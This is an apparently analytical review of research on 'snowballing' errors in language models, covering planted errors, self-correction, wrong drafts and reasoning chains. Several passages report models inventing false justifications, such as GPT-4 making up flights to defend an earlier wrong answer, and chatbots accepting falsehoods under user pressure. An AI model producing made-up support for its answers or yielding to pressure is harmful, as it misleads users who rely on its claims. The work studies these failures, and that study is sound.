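The 2024 rerun gives some reason to take this seriously. GPT-3.5's errors on primes rose from 68% to 95%, while the share of false factors that it rejected rose from 37% to 99%. A stronger tendency to answer no would raise both figures. Other changes to the model might also have raised them, but the higher rejection rate is only weak evidence that the model had become better at division.

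This objection does not apply to the other two sets, where a model has to say yes to make a mistake. GPT-4 gave a wrong yes to 88% of the flight questions, then rejected 94% of the flights it had invented. Asked about John P. Hale, it confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire, denied that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania and named the right college. A model might still lean toward yes on questions about routes and toward no on questions about single flights. Ruling that out would require also asking about true claims, such as the four real flights in the route from F to I, and counting how many the model wrongly rejects. Zhang and colleagues do not report this false-alarm rate. The flight results are still the most convincing of the three, because the model only has to look up a flight in a list.

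### What the error rates measure

The error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary questions. GPT-4 got only 12% of the flight questions right, while random yes-or-no answers would get about half right. The model must have had a strong bias toward yes, and the correct answer to every flight question was no.

A dispute in the summer of 2023 showed how misleading this kind of test can be. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 about 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the score dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* then tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite.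 GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. None of the four versions could really tell primes from composites.

So GPT-4's 25% on Zhang and colleagues' primes probably reflects its default answer more than its arithmetic, and a mix of primes and non-primes might have given a score near 50%. GPT-4 may also have ranked below GPT-3.5 only because more of its default answers were wrong. *SCE* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of several models, reuses the prime and senator sets, each of which has the same correct answer throughout, while *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) mixes primes with non-primes that look prime, such as 2²⁷ − 1.

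The step-by-step result for primes now looks less impressive as well. Chen and colleagues had also told the models to think step by step. In an example that AI as Normal Technology quotes, the March GPT-4 listed the possible divisors of 19997, stated that none of them divided it and concluded that it was prime, without doing any of the divisions. Answering this way scores 100% on a set made up entirely of primes. Zhang and colleagues noted in the 2023 version that some correct answers rested on invalid reasoning. GPT-4's error rate on primes fell from 75% to 7%, but this may be partly because its default answer changed from "not prime" to "prime".

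The share of false claims that a model rejects is less exposed to this problem, because Zhang and colleagues calculate it only from wrong answers.

### Does a rejected claim show what caused it?

On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high rejection rates that the models had the knowledge to recognise the claims as wrong. That alone does not show that the earlier answers caused the false claims. GPT-4 might, for instance, have wrongly associated 9677 with 13 before it wrote "No", and this association could have produced both the answer and the factorisation. A differently worded question in a new session might not trigger the association.

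A direct test would be to start GPT-4's reply with "Yes" and see how it continues. On the prime-number questions, a reply that began "Yes, 9677 is prime" would almost certainly not go on to give a factorisation. For the senator questions, the step-by-step experiment comes close to such a test. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "Yes" 153 times when it answered first and never when it reasoned first. The step-by-step prompt also gave the model more computation and may have changed the answer it gives by default, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of committing to an answer. Still, it is fair to conclude that in many cases the model would not have made the false claim if it had not already given the wrong answer.

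How far this carries over to other writing is harder to tell, because a wrong answer to these questions has no true justification. Once a model has said that 9677 is not prime, it can explain itself falsely, take the answer back or stop. GPT-4 took its answer back in a small number of cases. By contrast, a model that gives the wrong closing date in a history of a footbridge can still follow it with many true statements. The experiments show that models will make up support when no true support exists, but they don't measure how often models do so when they could write something true instead.

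A model's rejection of a claim in a new session also doesn't show that it was uncertain when it wrote the claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* tested a common hallucination detector that resamples a model's answer and measures how much the meaning varies. In four Qwen3 models, the signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. A model may also not stick to its rejection. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Georgia Tech had five chatbots write true and false statements about films and novels, judge those statements and then respond to a user who pressed a falsehood on them. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, none was fully consistent about its own statements, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time under pressure.

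### Later tests of recognition

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran a better-controlled version of the comparison on fourteen open models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and measured how often the model still reached the right final answer. One model explained at length that 1 + 1 is 2 when a user wrote that it is 3, but when the same sentence appeared as its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it. A model can't pass this test just by tending to answer no, because it has to produce the correct answer.

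Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average was 64.5%, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. The models clearly had the knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues had argued, but often failed to use it on text in their own turn.

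It is less clear whether the models failed because the text was their own. A model continues a reply already under way when the error is in its own text, but starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of starting a new reply. Nam and colleagues placed wrong answers in earlier turns and found about the same harm whether the answer came from the user or the model. Starting a new turn may therefore matter more than who made the mistake.

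Tsui tested natural errors by taking mistakes that models had made in mathematics and factual answers and presenting them again as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, compared with 67% to 94% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The tasks differed, and Zhang and colleagues also gave more help by picking out the false claim and asking only about that, while Tsui's models had to notice the error on their own. An agent rereading its notes also has to find errors without being shown where they are, so its situation is closer to Tsui's test.

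Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B is an open model that can run with or without extended reasoning. With an error planted in its reply, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% of the time with it. A planted error is a milder test than the complete wrong drafts used in *Contextual Drag*.

Garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes Zhang and colleagues' questions. By default it runs only a short version of the flight set. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and the non-reasoning version of Kimi K2 both passed all 100 questions, while Google's Gemma 3n E4B, an even smaller model, passed 90. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 12% of the full set correctly.

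These scores show little more than that models have largely stopped opening with a hasty yes. According to the garak documentation, the detector passes any reply that doesn't begin with the wrong word, so a model could reason its way to an invented flight and still pass. The questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. The test has no second stage in which the model judges its own claims, and nobody appears to have published a full two-stage rerun on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

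Reasoning models still invent connections in similar problems. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several newer models on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. All of them sometimes added links that were not in the prompt, which could make a solvable problem look impossible. The invented link could come first and lead the model to a wrong answer, whereas GPT-4 had invented flights to defend an answer it had already given.

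## Experiments that plant errors in earlier turns

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models made their own mistakes, so there was no way to see how the same answer would have continued from a correct start. Experimenters can make that comparison if they write the mistakes themselves. A chat model's only record of a conversation is the transcript that the developer's software sends with each request, and the software can send an edited one. The experimenter replaces some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, asks the next question and scores the reply. The experimenter also runs the same conversation with correct answers in those places and compares the results.

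### A running sum with false totals

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that a model could fail only in carrying it out. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the replies should be 88 and 57.

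The models first ran unaided. All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The models had trouble keeping a total up to date while looking up numbers, though they did lookup and addition almost perfectly over long runs when each was the only task.

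To test whether length or earlier mistakes caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, so that length was the same in every version of the conversation. The version with no errors in its history, which they call "healed", shows the effect of length alone.

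Both causes mattered. With a healed history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. A wrong total at turn 60 contains no information about the number attached to the word at turn 100, and the scoring gives credit for a correct addition to a wrong total, so the extra errors are new mistakes brought on by the planted ones, not just old errors carried forward.

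Larger models were much more accurate over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all without extended reasoning, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. Their accuracy still dropped steadily as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce self-conditioning, and in one chart caption they go further and say that scale increases it. The stronger claim calls for some caution, because a model that starts near 100% can lose more accuracy than one that already does badly on a clean history.

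Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, however, stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. A model keeping a running sum can ignore its earlier replies because the user's turns still list every word, but an agent writing a long report often has to use what it wrote before. Reasoning models have also proved less robust when the context contains a complete but wrong draft solution to the problem they are solving.

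Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not give the same protection. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing at each turn still got worse as the error rate rose.

### How many errors it takes

The two-rate model assumes that a single error makes the next one more likely, but in at least one experiment a single error had almost no effect. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes this test of a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The author published the plan before collecting any data. The report corrects a bug that affected its first version, and the fix changed the data dramatically.

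Each question offered two words to choose from, as in "Apples are (red/blue)". The author showed the model a transcript in which it had answered between zero and ten questions, all wrongly, and then asked one more. The author tested this with ten versions of the instructions. Under seven of them, including one that told the model to answer correctly, GPT-3.5's error rate hardly changed after one or two wrong answers and passed 10% only after at least three. It then rose roughly linearly, to about 70% after ten.

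Instructions could make the model's error rate rise much sooner. An instruction to be as accurate as it had been so far pushed its error rate above 90% after four wrong answers, and the rate stayed there. Telling the model that it was superintelligent, which some people had expected to strengthen the effect, made no measurable difference.

A slow start followed by a steady climb looks more like the model in which every past error adds to the risk than like the two-rate model. It also fits the text-prediction account, in which GPT-3.5 starts with strong evidence that the answers will be truthful and it takes several wrong ones to outweigh that evidence.

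But GPT-3.5 may have treated the transcript as a game in which the player has to pick the wrong word, since nobody gets the colour of apples wrong by accident, let alone ten such questions in a row. The author did not test a mixture of right and wrong answers, which would be harder to read as a game. The running sum is less open to this objection, at least at low error rates, because a few wrong totals among many right ones look like ordinary slips. Burns, Ye and others found in 2022 that most models resisted wrong answers placed before a question, so the outcome evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

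### The same question, answered wrongly several times

In both of these experiments, each turn asked for something new. Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, so they mainly measured persistence. In their transcripts, a user poses a problem, the model gives a wrong answer, and the user poses the problem again without comment, up to five times in most tests. In other runs, the user suggests the wrong answer. The researchers call the result "pigeonholing" because the model settles on a narrow set of answers from the context.

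The study used ten tasks to test GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Wrong answers in the context lowered the accuracy of the three commercial models by an average of 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on programming. The programming figure comes from 50 problems per model, all of which that model had failed at its first attempt, so it applies to work near the limit of each model's ability.

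Repeated wrong answers lowered accuracy further. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, three of the small open models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after five. The decline was nearly steady as the number of wrong answers rose from one to five.

Nam and colleagues examined the wrong answers that the seven open models gave to graduate-level science questions with four options after ten repetitions. Between 75% and 99% of these answers, depending on the model, matched the planted one. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. A model's accuracy on a question before the planted errors was also a poor predictor of its accuracy after them.

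The models also repeated correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs when asked 50 times to solve a small programming problem. When the transcript already showed it giving one correct solution five times, it wrote the same program all 50 times. Much of pigeonholing therefore seems to be a general tendency to repeat what is in the context, which does harm only when the context is wrong. Models' persistence in errors may not need a separate explanation.

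The set-up probably exaggerates this effect. Real users seldom ask the same question five times in the same words without reacting to the answer, and five identical replies in a row strongly suggest that the sixth should be the same. An agent that retries a failing step can produce a similar transcript, although it usually receives an error message each time.

### Whether the error has to be the model's own

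A planted error is the model's "own" only because it appears in a turn labelled as the model's. The model may not have written it, or even have been likely to write it. Whether the label matters is therefore a separate question from whether it matters who wrote the error.

Nam and colleagues found that errors in finished turns did broadly similar harm whether the transcript attributed them to the user or to the model. The large blind spot that Tsui measured may therefore depend on the error being in a reply the model was still writing.

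Training data may explain why errors are harder to correct in an unfinished reply. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, in several collections of example answers that developers use for training. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 respectively. The training examples for a model trained only on ordinary collections include many replies to other people's mistakes but very few replies that change course partway through.

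Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. Tsui recorded the models' internal activity on the same error under each label and calculated the average difference. While a model was processing an error in its own reply, Tsui then shifted its activity by that difference to make it resemble the activity for a user's error. Both models corrected more of their own mistakes as a result, while shifts of the same size in a random direction generally did little. This is good evidence that the models represent whose turn a statement is in and that this affects how they respond to it. Like Tsui's main experiment, though, it doesn't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of starting a new reply.

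An error can do damage even if the model didn't make it. In the multiple-choice tests, Nam and colleagues picked the wrong option at random, and the models still adopted it. The false totals in the running sum were artificial as well. Nam and colleagues suspect that a model's real mistakes do more harm than random ones, because the model already leans toward them before it sees them in the context. That is plausible, but they did not test the two kinds side by side on the same problems.

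### Conversations in which nobody planted an error

Natural conversations also go wrong in a way that resembles snowballing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

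All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across turns than when they received it in full at the start, by 39% on average. Models that received all the pieces at once as a list kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had not lost any important information. Laban and colleagues found that the models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that solution after receiving the facts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

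The experiment has no version in which the early solutions are correct, so it doesn't by itself show that errors in them caused the later failures. One variant comes close to testing this. The user ended the piecemeal conversation with a message restating everything, so the model had all the facts in one place, as it did with the list. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

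| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in a list | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then a full restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o recovered about half of what it had lost. The remaining 14-point gap between the list and the restatement must come from the conversation in between, which contained the model's premature answers but also made the input longer.

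Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliability in the models. That could well explain the first wrong assumption, but it is less convincing for the errors that remained after the user had fully specified the task.

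A more direct test removes the model's earlier text from natural conversations. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished piecemeal conversations from five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. If the models' own words had been the main cause of the low scores, this should have raised the scores sharply.

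Replacing the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised their scores from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from zero to one. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered the scores by between 0.14 and 0.22, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss. Shorter context does not explain the gain, because in a smaller sample of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies helped just as much as using it once.

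The average effect is small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to outside software but fell by 0.13 in programming, perhaps because the deleted replies contained code worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies. Among tasks scored only as right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Since the edit deletes sound work along with mistakes, its average effect is probably smaller than the harm done by the mistakes alone.

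Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. Replies close to the end mattered no more than earlier ones. Some of these improvements must be luck, because each conversation had about six replies and so about six chances to improve. When they ran 60 of the most effective replacements two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

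There is less evidence from agents. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for cases in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed the task. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent repeatedly rephrased its search and paged through irrelevant results.

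These percentages are impressions from reading the runs, which were not compared with corrected versions. An agent may keep repeating the same steps because its context is full of failed searches, or because it would have no better idea even with a clean context. Sinha and colleagues call the failures "similar to self-conditioning", and add that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement. Most of the failures also look more like persistence in an error than like the spread of errors that the running-sum experiment measured.

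### What planting leaves out

The cause of a natural error is usually still present at the next step. If the footbridge agent misread a date because the inspection report was a poor scan, it is likely to misread other dates on the same page, whatever its context contains. Planting an error in a clean document removes this shared cause, so the method can isolate the effect of the context. For the same reason, it can't measure how often one error follows another in ordinary use, or how much of that comes from snowballing. It also can't measure how often the first error occurs, because the experimenter decides that.

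Natural errors also tend to come with reasons. This made it difficult for Sinha and colleagues to plant errors in written reasoning. If they changed only the final total, it contradicted the correct working above it, and the experiment tested how the model handles a contradiction. If they wrote faulty working instead, they had to decide whether to put the mistake in the lookup or the addition, and how often. They judged a properly controlled version to be unmanageable and drew their main conclusions from models whose earlier turns contained only answers.

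Tsui is similarly cautious about the 64.5% blind spot, saying that its size results from the controlled design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use. The models' low catch rate for natural mistakes also suggests that planted ones are easier to catch.

Edited transcripts also leave out how users and programs would react to an error. The user in a planted conversation never objects, and no program crashes. Li and colleagues had the same limitation with natural conversations, since they replayed the user's original messages even where a different reply from the model would have led the user to write something else. In real work, such reactions may stop an error early, or they may entrench it if the user accepts the wrong answer and builds on it.

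Resistance to planted errors may not carry over to natural ones either. Nam and colleagues trained small models on transcripts with planted mistakes, and the models became much better at answering correctly despite them. When the same models made several attempts at a problem and saw their own earlier failures, the training did not reliably help. Even if a model can ignore a wrong answer in its context, it may still be unable to solve the problem.

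## Wrong drafts and wrong steps in reasoning

A model that fails at a hard problem has usually written out its reasoning along with the wrong answer. Developers often feed this failed draft back to the model so that it can find the mistake and try again. This helps only if the model gains more from the draft than it loses by being led into the same mistakes.

### Early attempts at self-correction

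*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models could correct their own reasoning. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its context. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89%, and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

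Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but their software used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell because GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Most of the first answers were right, so the decline came mainly from unnecessary corrections and is weak evidence about snowballing.

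Reasoning models are much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports scores on a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a worked solution. In multistep arithmetic, OpenAI's o3 found it 91% of the time and GPT-4 44%. In a bracket-matching task, o3 scored 89% and GPT-4 17%. But a model that can find the mistake in a draft may still follow the draft in other ways.

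### Solving a problem with a failed draft in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Yun Cheng and three colleagues at Princeton tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems, and the others covered science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. They tested the three proprietary models only on the mathematics because of the cost.

Eight open models first attempted every task without help, and the three best on each task supplied its drafts. The researchers kept only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition. Each model attempted each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The drafts contained the worked solution but not the hidden thinking before it. The researchers prompted the model to check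 each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
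| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

With one wrong draft, GPT-5 got just one fewer answer right out of 160 on AIME 2024, though it lost about six points on two of the other competitions. The Gemini results need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores on AIME 2025 in all three conditions, which may be a copying error. The open models had large losses on nearly every task. The main exception was one of the hardest competitions, where a few weak models did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one, perhaps because stronger models had written the drafts.

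Extra attempts did not make up the loss. GPT-OSS-20B got at least one of five attempts right on 83% of the AIME 2024 problems without a draft, but on 40% with one wrong draft.

These figures measure the harm from drafts known to be wrong, on problems that good models sometimes fail. In ordinary use many drafts would be right, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally raised accuracy a good deal. A wrong draft can also do harm when another model wrote it. GPT-OSS-20B was not among the three best models on any task, so all the accuracy it lost in these tests was due to other models' mistakes.

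The comparison has a further weakness, because adding the draft also meant adding an instruction to check it. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41%. About two-thirds of its fall from 52% therefore depended on being told to check. Wrong drafts do cause harm, but this result, the most striking example, overstates it. The instruction also contributed, to varying degrees, to the model's falls in the other three competitions. In the number puzzle, however, it made almost no difference to this model, and on the science questions it helped Nemotron-32B, which scored 49% with it and 39% without.

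### How closely a new attempt follows the old one

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the draft influenced the model's approach or merely distracted it. To find out, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four whole numbers into an expression equal to 24, using each number once. Any expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an arithmetic operation at each fork. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

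Suppose that the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that a failed draft proposes (8 − 4) × (6 − 2), which equals 16. Its tree has a multiplication at the top and a subtraction on each side:

- draft: × [ − (8, 4), − (6, 2) ], which gives 16
- new attempt A: × [ − (8, 4), + (6, 2) ], which gives 32
- new attempt B: ÷ [ × (8, 6), − (4, 2) ], which gives 24

Attempt A differs from the draft by one label, the second minus sign, so its distance is 1. Attempt B needs four new labels (the top operation, the operation on the left, and the two swapped numbers), so its distance is 4. A model that keeps adjusting the draft will tend to produce attempts like A, although here changing a single operation never gives 24.

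After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote expressions noticeably closer to it than they did without a draft. The same pattern held with two drafts, when the researchers measured the distance to the nearer one, and it remained when they removed the permission to reuse sound ideas. A small distance is not a fault in itself, since a correct solution may lie one change away from a failed one. But together with the fall in accuracy, it suggests that the models kept to the draft's approach even when they changed its answer, which a search for repeated false statements would miss.

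### After the verdict "incorrect"

Telling models that a draft is wrong usually reduces the harm but does not remove it, which suggests that failing to notice the mistake is only part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. Most models did better than with an unlabelled draft, but on most tasks they still scored lower than with no draft. Nemotron-32B recovered to 77% on AIME 2024, against 84% with no draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it in all four competitions, falling from 44% to 25% on AIME 2024.

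On the general-knowledge test, several models scored higher with a draft and the warning than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B rose from 67% to 80%. The questions are multiple choice, so knowing that the draft is wrong eliminates one option. This can't fully explain the gain, because the science questions are also multiple choice and showed no such improvement.

The researchers also looked at the runs in which a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B scored 93% in these runs, higher than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%, well below its original 52%. Selecting these runs favours high scores and may explain some of Nemotron's gain, because a model that judges the draft correctly probably understands the problem better than usual. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is hard to interpret because the checking instruction alone greatly lowered its mathematics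 scores. In the number puzzle, where the instruction did not lower its score, GPT-OSS-20B recovered completely after a correct verdict.

The evidence from Qwen3-32B is cleaner because the model generally did no better without the checking instruction. After correctly rejecting the draft, it still lost 12 points on the science questions and 8 in the number puzzle. Correctly rejecting a bad draft therefore reduces its influence but does not reliably end it. Even after rejecting a draft in the Game of 24, the models generally wrote new expressions that were closer to it than those they wrote without a draft.

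Repeating the process can lower accuracy further. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem and then rewrote its solution over several rounds, each time using its previous solution as a draft. Accuracy declined gradually even though some of the drafts were right, as they would be in practice. It improved steadily when the researchers instead took a majority vote among independent attempts. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar decline in models without extended reasoning.

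### One wrong step in a chain of thought

A reasoning model can also make an error in its chain of thought, before it writes a draft. Researchers study this by interrupting the chain of thought, inserting an error and letting the model continue.

von Recum and colleagues did this with nine open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition problems that all nine had solved, cut each model's own chain at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and inserted either a faulty step or a made-up mathematical fact. The model then continued eight times from the same point, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. In most cases, the models were almost perfectly robust. Errors near the start did more damage, and smaller models were more vulnerable.

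Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to have helped. When another model rewrote the chain in a different style, it kept the content but dropped many of these expressions, and accuracy fell even though nobody had inserted an error. Recovery can also lengthen the chain. Some disruptions in the study, which included irrelevant text as well as errors, made it more than three times as long.

A model can recover from an error without openly correcting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four small and mid-sized models. In one case, the model reached $20 in its reasoning because of the error, then gave the correct answer, $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors in school mathematics problems, but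 in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after reasoning that ended in the wrong one. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 43% of the errors in the same problems and 82% in harder ones.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problem again from the beginning. The effect persisted on newly written problems, and when they hid the question and left the model only the flawed reasoning. A visible error in a chain of thought is therefore an unreliable sign that the answer is wrong.

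### Mistakes the models made themselves

Recovery was far rarer when the models had made the mistake themselves. Phan and colleagues also ran the same four models without inserting anything. When their thinking ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right in at most 11% of cases, and in two of the eight combinations of model and test it was never right. (The paper gives the rate as 1.9% or less, but this is a share of all problems, most of which the models had solved correctly.) The 11% figure leaves out mistakes that a model corrected before it finished thinking, so it understates recovery overall. The gap still makes sense, because a model that would normally add 3 and 4 correctly has a good chance of getting the sum right when it returns to it, while a model that has misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again.

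*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports how often models still reach the right answer when their reasoning contains at least one detected failure, counting mistakes corrected along the way. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, thinking models did so 41% of the time and ordinary models 18%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models did better, at 24.5% compared with 11% for thinking models. When no failure was detected, both kinds were right at least 96% of the time. These rates can't show how much damage the failures did, because models make more mistakes on harder problems.

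Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, avoided this difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters tried each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. The researchers selected the 2,147 problems it had solved 121 to 127 times, took one failed attempt at each, and had the model continue from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of that attempt. From a fresh start, the model solved these problems more than 94% of the time. As the opening from the failed attempt grew longer, accuracy tended to fall toward zero, though not always steadily. So even on problems it could nearly always solve, the model often failed to recover from its own bad start. This model is very small, however, and larger ones may recover more often.

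Larger models do have trouble with complete chains of thought that are wrong. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They started each model's thinking with a chain of thought from a weaker model that had led to a wrong answer. The models could change course, but their accuracy dropped sharply. Instructing them to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the chain helped more, but accuracy reached at most about half of its normal level.

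The same study also inserted chains of reasoning about a different question, for example one about photosynthesis in place of a polynomial, which separate recognizing an error from recovering from it more clearly than mathematical mistakes do. The large models almost always judged correctly whether such a chain addressed the question when asked. But when the first tenth of the chain was placed at the start of their own thinking, they often continued it. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had continued the irrelevant chain in 28. In 29 of the 30, the model had stopped to reconsider something, but only a detail within the wrong line of thought, so words such as "wait" evidently don't guarantee that a model is reconsidering the right thing.

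### Why two studies disagree about reasoning models

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning on the running-sum task in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with thinking enabled, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 24 points lower on AIME 2024 after reading one wrong draft. Both studies used the same family of models, so the difference in results must come largely from the tasks and what was in the models' context.

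Sinha and colleagues suggest that removing earlier thinking helps prevent the harm, but this can't be enough by itself, because Cheng and colleagues also removed the hidden thinking from their drafts and the harm remained. The results may differ because the removal left only a single number in the running sum but a full worked solution in the drafts.

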